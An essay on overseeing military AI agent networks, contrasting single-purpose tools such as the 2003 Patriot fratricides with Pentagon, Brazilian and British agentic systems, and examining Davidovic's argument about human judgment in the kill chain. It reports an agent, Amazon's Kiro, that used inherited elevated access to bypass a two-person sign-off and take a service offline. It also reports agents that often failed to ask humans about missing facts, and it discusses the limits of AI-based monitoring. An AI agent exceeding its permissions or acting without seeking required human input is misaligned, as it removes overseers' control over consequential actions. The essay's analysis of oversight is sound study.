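# Oversight of military AI that plans and acts across domains, compared with single-purpose tools

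## From single-purpose tools to agents with several functions

Armed forces have long used software that finds objects in radar and camera data, tracks them and, in air defence, helps crews fire at them. Most of this software consists of *single-purpose tools*, which engineers built, and officials tested and approved, for one function, such as detecting vehicles in images or intercepting missiles. In 2026 the United States began to field networks of *AI agents*, which cover more functions. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, that pursues a goal through many steps, using other software. A *broad-authority system* is an agent or network of agents with permission to plan or act in several functions at once.

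Single-purpose tools and agents with several functions both need someone to monitor them, test them before use, approve their actions and answer for the results. Military organisations learned these duties on single-purpose systems, and how well their habits carry over is a practical question now that agents are reaching military staffs.

A military AI system can be broad in the domains it covers or in the functions it performs. A *domain* is an area of operations (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), and a *function* is a kind of work, such as intelligence, targeting, logistics, cyber operations or policing. A program that labels ships, tanks and aircraft in satellite photographs covers three domains but performs one function, and a tester can check it against photographs with known contents. A program that reads intercepted messages, plans a naval patrol and drafts a file for the harbour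 police may operate only at sea, but it performs three functions, each with its own rules of evidence, chain of command and definition of a mistake. Oversight is hardest when a system covers several domains and performs several functions.

### A narrow system, badly overseen: Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and a small crew decides whether to launch a missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles. Under the rules, crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

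Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The British account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent, because the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad and based on models in use all over the world. The battery then sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning, and it did not answer. A second, unencrypted code could have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's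 communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the Patriot crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and the Board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In a second incident, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of how the Army fitted the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war. The units hit enemy missiles in nine and friendly aircraft in two, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent.

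The system's narrow purpose helped the investigators. They had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and only a few questions to answer: how the computer had classified the aircraft, which criteria it had used, which code was missing and what the crew could see. Most of the answers pointed to something a particular organisation could fix. Engineers could make the cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure, and air planners could route aircraft with the Patriot batteries in mind. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the war's Patriot incidents and found that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

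Tracing a failure is also different from finding someone at fault. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the contributory factors.

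Hawley traced the poor supervision of this single-purpose system to problems that began years before the war. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but software upgrades never fully fixed the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Meanwhile, the crews' role had gradually shifted from operating the system to supervising its automation. Designers had paid little attention to which tasks this left for people, or whether people could perform them. Training rewarded fast routine drills and trust in the machine.

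The Defense Science Board described a similar mismatch in terms of the *operating envelope*, the conditions and tasks for which a system has been tested and approved. Largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 coalition flights. The Board recommended more operator control.

The Patriot record shows that limiting a tool to one purpose does not by itself ensure good oversight. The system's relative simplicity made it easier to work out afterwards what had happened, but did not give the crew the information, training or time to prevent it. A fair comparison with broad-authority systems has to use this record as its baseline rather than an ideal tool under an ideal operator.

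### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), which argues for putting agents under military command, describes an agent as a model wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops. The tools connect the model to other software, such as a database, an email account, a map service or the system that schedules a surveillance drone. Memory holds earlier results for use in later steps. In the planning loop, the model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out through a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the software reaches the goal or, under a stopping rule, hands the matter to a person.

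Suppose a staff officer asks which ports could take a damaged destroyer this week. A chatbot would answer from its training data. An agent would query the list of ports, remove those without a free dry dock, check the weather on the route and draft a recommendation. It would choose each query based on the last result, without the officer specifying the intermediate steps.

What an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. A model with read access to a port database can produce a bad memo, but the same model can move a sensor if it is connected to the drone schedule. An administrator who adds that connection expands the system's authority without changing the model, so the expansion is easy to overlook.

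Larger systems use several agents. An *orchestration layer* splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to specialised agents and determines when to refer a decision to a human. The referral step deserves the most attention from overseers, because a person can reject only the decisions that the system refers to them.

Agents' reliability also varies unevenly between tasks. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a thirty-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who has seen an agent complete a hard task therefore cannot infer that it will complete an easy one. Nichols proposes qualifying agents task by task, as armed forces do with people.

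### What the Pentagon is fielding

In a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth committed the US military to becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense; a formal change would take an act of Congress.) Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". *Decision support* means a system offers information or options while a human formally decides. The *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Another project, Enterprise Agents, covers office work, and a third, GenAI.mil, gives three million military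 and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models.

The memorandum's less prominent orders may matter more for oversight. Hegseth let the department's AI office direct the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and required anyone who refused its requests to justify the refusal within seven days. Sharing data between functions lets an agent work across them. He also called for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth acknowledged the tradeoff, writing that the dangers of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what a model does and what people intend.

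Agent Network followed on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan defence intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. Palantir, the data company behind the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, supplies the command-and-control foundation, and Lumbra, a newer firm, the orchestration technology. Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that officials want units to draw agents from a common network instead of building stand-alone tools.

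The announcement includes an assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is a meaningful limit. As officially described, the system is not a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, which is the main concern of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. However, software discards nearly everything it has read between the continuous scan and the short list of options, and the assurance does not cover who reviews that step. The department also promised rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding.

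Agent Designer has spread faster, but for lower-stakes work. The department added it to GenAI.mil in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). Employees describe what they want in ordinary language, and the tool, which runs on Google's Gemini model, builds the agent. *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War's official notice, gave after-action reports, memos made from images and financial analysis as examples, and invited users to share their agents with their teams. By mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Google has since put the number of agents above half a million in *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a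 page it sponsored on Defense One.

Most of these agents are probably closer to a template than to a system with broad authority. They are authorised for unclassified work, and a human is supposed to review each draft. But Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported 1.7 million users in September and plans to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. The Army's cyber command went further in its plans, and by October its Task Force Lexington had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

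This many agents are hard to manage. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was not directly involved in Agent Network and was describing the department's agents generally, so the remark is evidence about the spread of agents across the department more than about that programme.

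The Pentagon is also consolidating separate systems into Maven, which combines data and intelligence for commanders and helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Stanley now wants to connect supply chains, logistics and procurement to it as well, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

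Stanley's office has become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office says its programmes continue without interruption, but that its website listed only two leaders in November and spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. Someone inside the department presumably knows who is responsible, but Congress and the public could find the person's name more easily before the change.

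### Programmes elsewhere

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, presents the most explicit design for a system that covers several domains and performs several functions. The researchers object that in existing military AI, one system identifies an object, another estimates its position, and a human has to combine the results. They propose an orchestration core that takes a request from a commander, analyst or staff officer, breaks it into subtasks and delegates them to agents with restricted access to data and tools. The design covers land, air, naval, submarine, space, cyber and electromagnetic operations.

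The agents would do four kinds of work. Decision support includes threat assessment, route planning and target ranking. Situational analysis continuously tracks friendly and enemy capabilities. Feasibility studies compare purchases and budgets. The fourth kind is suggesting countermeasures, which range from changing a ship's course to isolating part of a computer network. The researchers treat this kind as the most dangerous.

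Permissions vary with the level of use. Administrative agents have the most freedom, but they work with non-sensitive data and produce only reports. Strategic agents have access to consolidated intelligence but only write analyses. Operational agents propose courses of action for a commander to approve. Tactical agents may read live sensors but can only issue alerts and suggestions. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the design excludes autonomous offensive action.

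Braga and colleagues have not yet built a prototype of the scheme. They suggest testing one in a simulated joint exercise, where evaluators would record its speed, accuracy and resistance to attack, how often humans override it, how long approval takes, and what share of its recommendations arrive with complete evidence. The design has a gap, because the gate applies to recommendations, while the analysis that makes a recommendation look sensible reaches the commander with less scrutiny.

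Britain's Digital Targeting Web, by contrast, spans several domains but centres on targeting. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems rather than a single technology. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, calls it a "targeting superstructure" that must join sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, air and sea. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) defines targeting broadly, as the command process linking understanding and decisions to effects.

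Asgard, the British Army's part of the Digital Targeting Web, uses AI to identify and rank targets and then suggest weapons against them, according to Rozouvan in *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed*. In June 2026 the government allotted the web a further £1.8 billion, Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK DIP 2026*. Several bodies share responsibility for the web. One command answers for outcomes but has "limited authority to compel", a procurement group handles technical delivery, and each service refines its own targeting, according to RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*. Responsibility can be divided in this way even when no AI agents are involved.

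### The military case

The Patriot inquiries provide one of the better arguments for integration. The Defense Science Board found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield because air-defence systems did not reliably share what they tracked. The British Board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. *Data fusion*, which combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture, directly addresses this problem, and a system that does it well could save lives that an isolated tool would put at risk.

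A more ordinary reason for combining functions comes from staff work. Radha Plumb, who formerly headed the Pentagon's AI office, told Fortune (2025) that analysts moved between separate computers and pasted what they found into slides, so the information was going out of date as commanders used it. Braga and colleagues argue that joint operations also generate more data than people can analyse at the pace of the fighting. Some military decisions also involve several functions. Whether to begin a long air campaign depends on ammunition, spare parts and suppliers as well as on targets, and a tool confined to targeting will not detect a missile shortage.

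Competition is another argument for agents. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the same Pentagon office, told a conference that the military can no longer take five to ten years to bring in something new, Breaking Defense reported. On this view, delay also harms people, though they are harder to count. Supporters also deny that agents necessarily weaken responsibility. Nichols argues that a human subordinate becomes answerable when given an order but software does not, so the commander must own every authority and every risk.

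I find the argument from fusion stronger than the argument from speed.

Two inquiries into real deaths support the first. The second rests largely on officials' accounts of their own programmes, which cover how fast options arrive or how many people log in, but not whether decisions improved. Speed does not ensure good decisions, since the Patriot crew's system also worked quickly. The Defense Science Board asked for both better connections between systems and more operator control, and a broad-authority system provides better connections more readily than it provides operator control.

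### An invented example: the strait

In a hypothetical case, a government orders a joint task force to stop arms smuggling across a strait. The task force can call on satellites that photograph the ports and the water, a unit that intercepts messages, patrol ships that can follow and board vessels, a cyber team with access to a freight company's computers, and police on the near shore who can search warehouses and make arrests.

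With single-purpose tools, a detector marks vessels in the satellite images. An intelligence officer compares the marked vessels with the intercepted messages and picks out a small freighter. A naval officer decides whether to send a ship, the cyber team seeks its own authority to enter the company's network, and the police read the file and judge whether it justifies a warrant. The work is slow, and at each handover someone from another organisation can ask how the previous person reached their conclusion.

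With a broad-authority system, the commander types the order. The orchestration layer gives one agent the images and another the messages. When a phrase in a message seems to match the freighter, a third agent moves a satellite to watch it, a fourth prepares a request for the freight company's booking records, and a fifth drafts a police file on the ship's owner. The task force's rules let agents search data they already hold and redirect sensors without asking, but require human approval for boarding a ship, entering a computer network or arresting a person. Within minutes the commander has the freighter's name, a confidence score and three options: follow it, board it, or ask the police to detain the owner in port.

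No weapon has fired, and a human still takes every step that uses force. The table compares this system with the Patriot battery of 2003.

| | Single-purpose tool: Patriot battery, 2003 | Broad-authority system: the invented strait case |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Intercept incoming missiles | Stop arms smuggling, a goal the system must break into tasks |
| Inputs | Radar tracks and IFF replies | Satellite images, intercepted messages, ship movements, company records, police files |
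| Actions | Classify a track; launch if the crew decides to | Search data, redirect sensors, draft requests, propose boarding or arrest |
| Testing | Trials against known types of air threat, which had revealed misclassification before the war | Trials of each agent, plus the far more numerous combinations of agents, tools and data |
| Responsible person | The crew for the launch, under rules from higher command | The commander for the operation; naval, cyber and police officials for their own approvals; nobody yet for the links between them |

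## How interpretation and initiative pass from people to the system

The commander in the strait example approves every boarding, network intrusion and arrest. But by the time each request arrives, the software has already decided what the order means, where to look and which reports to rely on. With separate tools, officers and analysts made those choices, usually as an unnoticed part of another job.

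Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that passing interpretation and initiative to AI agents leaves human judgment without effect in the parts of the kill chain where those agents work. Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

### One order, step by step

A drug seizure in October 2025 shows the older division of labour, in which a machine detects and tracks a target while people choose it, confirm it and decide what to do about it. According to *Navy’s unmanned vessels key to $81 million cocaine seizure in Caribbean* (Williams, 2026), a joint task force designated a vessel of interest, an uncrewed boat detected and tracked it, and a US Navy ship intercepted it. The admiral in charge credited the team on the watch floor with identifying the vessel.

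Suppose the commander in the strait types "find the boats bringing arms across and stop them". The order doesn't specify whether "arms" includes only weapons such as rifles or also outboard motors that a militia could fit to attack boats. "Stop" could mean turning a boat back, seizing its cargo or arresting its crew. With separate tools, an intelligence officer would write down what to look for, a legal adviser would strike some of it out, and the police would interpret "stop" according to their own practice. In the broad-authority system, the language model in the orchestration layer turns the order into a working definition, perhaps small cargo vessels that switch off their position transmitters and have some link to a person in the intercepted messages. Nobody on the staff wrote that definition, and nobody will have read it unless the software displays it.

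The verb used to describe a task, such as "interdict" or "strike", can matter a great deal. *4th Fleet Completes FLEX in Key West* (Archer, 2026) describes an exercise in which drones, uncrewed boats, helicopters and a warship found, tracked and targeted a captured drug boat. The same chain of sensors supported both a law-enforcement interdiction and strikes that destroyed several captured boats.

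The software then divides the goal into sub-goals. It might assign agents to find suspect vessels, trace their owners and identify their cargo, but leave out the buyers on the far shore because the task force has little data about them. A planning staff could also leave out the buyers, but it would do so in a meeting, where someone might object.

In demonstrations, AI systems have already turned short orders into plans and commands for machines. Scout AI, a defence start-up, has staged strike missions with commands like "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield", according to *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots*. In a test that TechSpot described, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth of that size on an off-road vehicle and its drones. Each smaller model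 then issued its own commands to the machinery it controlled. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that the system submits its plan for approval before executing it, then monitors progress and adjusts the plan. A person therefore approves the initial plan, but not necessarily the later changes.

The agent next chooses which sensors to use. With separate tools, a collection manager, the officer who allocates sensor time, would consider competing requests for the satellite. The agent instead redirects the satellite to the freighter under its standing permission, leaving a neighbouring port unwatched that afternoon. Whoever wrote the rules probably thought redirecting a sensor was harmless, but it also determines what the task force will not see.

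Then the reports conflict. An intercepted message mentions a blue boat, the satellite image shows a green hull, and the port log places the freighter in dock on the night in question. An analyst could report the contradiction and let the naval officer decide what to make of it. The agent needs a single picture to plan from, so it weighs the sources, treats the port log as out of date and gives the match 80 per cent confidence. People often want an agent to reconcile sources in this way. In an example from Davidovic, a radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera puts it at 38, and an agent recognises one vehicle seen from different angles with different delays, where cruder software would report two. The port log is a harder case because it might be correct, which would mean the freighter was in dock that night.

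The agent's memory also affects the score. Last month the task force boarded another ship belonging to the same company and found rifles, and the agent stored the result. It now needs less evidence to flag any ship the company owns. A watch officer would remember the rifles too, but would hand over at the end of the shift to someone who could ask whether one seizure is good evidence about a whole fleet.

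Finally, the agent has to decide when to ask a human. Nobody faced this choice with separate tools, because the detector stopped at its output and the work waited for a person. In the strait, the rules require approval before an agent enters a computer network but let it search data the task force already holds. Suppose a stored email contains a password for the freight company's booking system. Using the password could count as searching held data or as entering a network, so the model has to interpret the rule. Davidovic argues more generally that even when programmers write explicit instructions for seeking human input, a language model in the orchestration layer will interpret them.

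That claim is slightly too strong, because ordinary code can block every outside connection that lacks an officer's signature, regardless of how the model interprets its actions, and would catch the password. But the block works only if the permissions behind it are set correctly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

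The commander depends on the agent to notice when it should ask about anything that fixed code cannot define in advance. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human questions. One task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Four leading models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the facts, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to judge for themselves what to ask.

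Those pass rates make the problem look worse than it is, because the designers made each task impossible to complete unless every gap was filled. The share of gaps the models asked about is a fairer measure, and it ranged from 14 to 61 per cent depending on the model and the kind of task. Stronger models have appeared since, and Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model by training it on when to ask. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11 per cent when it had only the written task, a difference that may persist in newer models. Many ambiguities become apparent only once work has begun, so even a careful commander cannot remove them all from the order beforehand.

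When agents ask more often, they can delay one another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that several agents may share one human, so a question that an agent could have resolved itself may hold up another that only the human can answer. This could happen in the strait, where all five agents report to one commander.

The system also selects what information reaches the commander. The University of Michigan's *LLM-Enabled Operation Management of Multi-Agent Systems*, a project to help one operator manage ten or more agents, uses a language model to break a command into feasible subtasks and to condense the incoming data, highlighting whatever matters to the original command. This is sensible engineering, but it means the wording of the command affects both what the agents do and what the commander is told. A summary organised around arms smuggling could easily omit an unrelated fishing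 boat in distress beside the freighter.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic limits her claim to agents that run on language models and do data fusion or battle management in lethal operations. Her model is Lattice, a command system from the defence firm Anduril that joins thousands of sensors and weapons into one picture, though she notes that there is no public evidence that Lattice has such an agent at its core. She grants that agents would do this work better than older fusion software. If a commander announces mid-operation that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, the older software can do little with that information unless its programmers anticipated it. An agent could detect that three cameras caught a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing and identify the likely truck.

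Her argument is that the usefulness and the loss of control have the same source, in four features:

- **Initiative** is the capacity to do things that would otherwise need human input, such as tasking another sensor, and to determine when to seek that input. It moves what Davidovic calls normative and epistemic authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally significant choices. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and the obligation to form the beliefs on which those choices rest.
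- **Interpretation** covers reading radio transcripts, patrol reports and images together, and also reading the rules that are supposed to govern the agent. It moves epistemic authority, and it adds opacity, which makes it harder to attribute a bad outcome to anyone.
- **Goal-orientedness** means turning a directive such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into sub-goals and reordering them when a new radar track appears. The commander's intent then passes through the model's version of it.
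- **Dynamic memory** lets an agent raise its assessment of a quiet sector because a similar pattern once preceded an ambush. Two situations that look identical to an observer may therefore get different treatment, and the observer cannot easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

Armies use many complex systems even though they are opaque. Davidovic thinks agents are different because they conflict with the requirement for human judgment and control, which most governments say they accept. The rolling text of CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the draft under negotiation in the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. She finds the same concern in the report of an international commission on responsible military AI, which warns that human judgment in decisions about force may erode.

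Governments disagree about what human judgment consists of and when people should exercise it, so Davidovic proposes a minimum requirement that it be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense, meaning the factors people would mention first if asked why events went as they did. She argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis are usually the main reasons why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent takes the initiative and does the interpreting in that work, human judgment is no longer a key part of the explanation, and the requirement is not met.

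In the strait, someone might ask why the navy boarded this freighter. With separate tools, the answer is that an intelligence officer connected it to a message and a naval officer found the connection convincing. With the agents, the answer is that software connected it to a message and scored the match, and an officer approved the boarding. The approval was necessary, since the ship would otherwise have sailed on, but Davidovic holds that being a necessary cause is not enough. (A peaceful boarding falls outside her claim about lethal operations, though the mechanism would be the same if the crew opened fire.)

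Two things weaken Davidovic's argument. First, it extends a norm from one kind of system to another. The treaty draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, while a system like Agent Network, as officials describe it, only prepares options. The extension may be right, but the negotiators have not agreed to it. Second, the draft has moved away from her test. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that negotiators deleted an earlier passage asking states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them.

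Read strictly, the test can also fail a single-purpose tool that nobody would call an agent. Anyone explaining the loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003 would first mention that the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot differs from an agent in that people had set its classification rules before the war, and the British Board could examine them afterwards and find them too broad. An agent forms much of its criterion for selecting targets during the operation, from the order, the data and its memory. In a broad-authority system, the rule that picked out the target may therefore have no human author. This thesis is narrower than Davidovic's and easier to defend.

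### Objections and replies

Before deployment, engineers design the agent and officials test it. Participants in the treaty talks increasingly agree that people can exercise judgment at this stage, even over weapons that later select targets alone. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that judgment can be too remote from an outcome to serve the purposes for which people want it, among them safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. An agent that revises its sub-goals and draws on its own history may do something that neither the developer's nor the commander's intent can explain.

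Davidovic calls "how remote is too remote?" one of the most important questions in the debate, but she does not answer it. Her reply also assumes that the system has all four features at full strength. A developer can erase an agent's memory between missions or limit it to a fixed list of sub-goals, and the judgment of designers and testers would then explain more of what the agent does.

She takes live monitoring more seriously, and concedes that true oversight would satisfy at least some of the people who insist on human judgment, but she doubts that it is possible. The agents take too many steps too quickly for a person to follow, so another AI system would have to monitor them, and the human would supervise that system. The human would then be judging whether the monitoring software works rather than whether the freighter carries rifles.

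This argument is persuasive about checking every step, but heads of intelligence have never overseen their analysts that way. They sample the work, look hardest at surprising conclusions, and ask for warning of particular events. Some of these methods can be applied to agents without using a second language model. Ordinary code can alert an officer whenever an agent moves a satellite or stops using a source it relied on an hour before, though it is unclear whether anyone would have time to read the alerts.

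Officials defend these systems mainly on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. In the Department of War's announcement of Agent Network's launch, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Davidovic objects that reasoning over a subset of data that an agent selected is not human judgment in any substantive sense. Time pressure weakens such approvals further, but her objection would apply even if the commander had unlimited time.

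She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a witness saw someone resembling the suspect near a murder, and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor, acting in good faith, charges an innocent person. What the officer included and left out explains most of why this happened, and the prosecutor's signature on the charging papers explains very little.

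### Human filters and software filters

The comparison is awkward because the filter in it is a person. A human judgment does explain the wrongful charge, but it is the police officer's. Commanders have always depended on people to filter information for them, including staff who reduce thousands of reports to a page or two. If relying on what others select leaves commanders with no real judgment of their own, this was already true long before language models.

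Under the doctrine of mission command, a commander states an intent and subordinates work out how to achieve it, if necessary while out of contact. Nichols, who runs dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, wants the Pentagon to manage agents this way. Armies already encourage subordinates to interpret orders and take initiative, so delegating interpretation and initiative cannot be the whole problem.

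The clearest difference between human and AI filters is accountability. A court can question and punish the police officer who hid the alibi, and knowing this gives police a reason to disclose such evidence. AI agents cannot be held accountable in this way, which is why Nichols wants commanders to take responsibility for every risk. That settles who is responsible, but a commander can accept blame for a strike and still be unable to explain why the software picked that building.

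Separate organisations also filter information for different reasons. In the older version of the strait case, the police had reason to look for the port log because they had to consider what a court would accept. The naval officer had reason to ask how sure the analyst was because he was about to send sailors to board a ship. An orchestration layer gives all five agents the same working definition. Someone could design an agent to doubt the others, but in the older arrangement the division of labour produced that doubt without anyone having to design it.

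In other respects software may be the better filter. People forget what they discarded and later give tidier reasons than they had at the time. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center in favour of planning agents observes that human planners under the stress of conflict fall back on their own side's way of fighting and lose sight of the enemy's, and proposes using agents to keep the enemy in view. An agent can also store every report it set aside and attach the strongest contrary ones to its recommendation. Disclosure rules in criminal law similarly oblige the authorities to hand over evidence that helps the accused, such as an alibi. A military could demand the same of its agents, although a model would still be judging which contrary evidence is strongest.

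Davidovic therefore shows that a final signature is not in itself a judgment about the target, and that calling it one hides where the selection happened. This is important but narrower than her title suggests, because she has not shown that no arrangement of people around a fusion agent could supply the missing judgment. The obstacles she identifies are partly technical, but many arise from design choices and because nobody has accepted responsibility for the filter.

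### What Davidovic proposes instead of a ban

Davidovic's premises seem to support a ban on agents for data fusion and intelligence analysis, but she rejects one as unrealistic because militaries and civilian industries already use them. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. Existing use alone is a weak reason, since most states banned anti-personnel mines after decades of laying them. Recent diplomacy supports her position better. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree even to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, after opposition from the United States, Russia and others, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group received two more years to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.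 Binding rules for agents that only advise seem even further off.

Davidovic wants governments to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it cannot work. There, she writes, a nominal human is "window dressing" and draws attention away from measures that might help. These include new testing methods, such as red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an enemy would, and trials of people and agents working together. She also wants oversight mechanisms in the software itself, such as parts of the orchestration layer that no language model interprets, and "counterfactual real-time processing". The latter presumably means rerunning a decision with altered inputs to see whether the result changes. In the strait, that could mean deleting the record of last month's rifles from the system's memory and checking whether the freighter still scores 80 per cent.

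Where governments keep human judgment as a safeguard, she recommends that they limit how far removed it can be from the outcome, and base that limit on why they want a human involved. Someone who cares only about safety might accept a well-tested machine with no person nearby, but someone who thinks human dignity requires a person to consider each death could not. She adds that people who supervise monitoring agents will need different training and rules of responsibility, because they are judging the monitors and not the target.

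The proposal to rely less on human judgment is the riskiest of these. A defence ministry could drop the human check at once, arguing that it was ineffective, and postpone the safeguards meant to replace it. Human Rights Watch starts from a similar worry about autonomous weapons but calls for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. If Davidovic is right that a prohibition is out of reach, governments should adopt her testing and software safeguards before they reduce their reliance on human judgment.

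### Agency as a property of the organisation

Davidovic traces the problem to features of the software. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes several philosophical views of agency. On the internalist view, agency is a property of the technical system, so evaluators test the model. On the embodied view, it depends on how a machine copes with its surroundings, so they test an undersea vehicle, for example, in real currents. On the relational view, which CSIS prefers for defence, agency arises from the arrangement of technology, people and institutions rather than from the software alone. An agent's nature then depends on which databases it can reach, how its interface presents options, how far its operators trust it and which decisions the rules delegate to it.

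CSIS notes that companies define "agent" differently. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to include them. A defence ministry that orders "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than it realised. CSIS also imagines a military that buys a simple planning assistant and finds effects that testing the model alone would not reveal: staff debate less, the planning cycle has changed, and nobody knows whether the officers or the software are responsible for a bad plan.

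The brief therefore proposes classifying each system by six questions, which the strait case can illustrate.

| Question from CSIS | Answer in the strait |
|---|---|
| Position in the workflow: does the system generate options, route information or execute decisions? | It does all of these, since it drafts options, passes findings between agents and moves satellites |
| Delegated authority: what can it start alone, and what needs approval? | It can search held data and redirect sensors; boarding, network entry and arrest need approval |
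| Teaming: does it work with people or with other agents? | The five agents work mostly with one another, and people join at the approvals |
| Accountability: who is responsible when it acts? | The commander answers for the operation and other officials for their approvals, but nobody for the definition of a suspect vessel |
| Temporal scope: how do earlier design and workflow processes shape its output? | A seizure last month raises the score of every ship the company owns |
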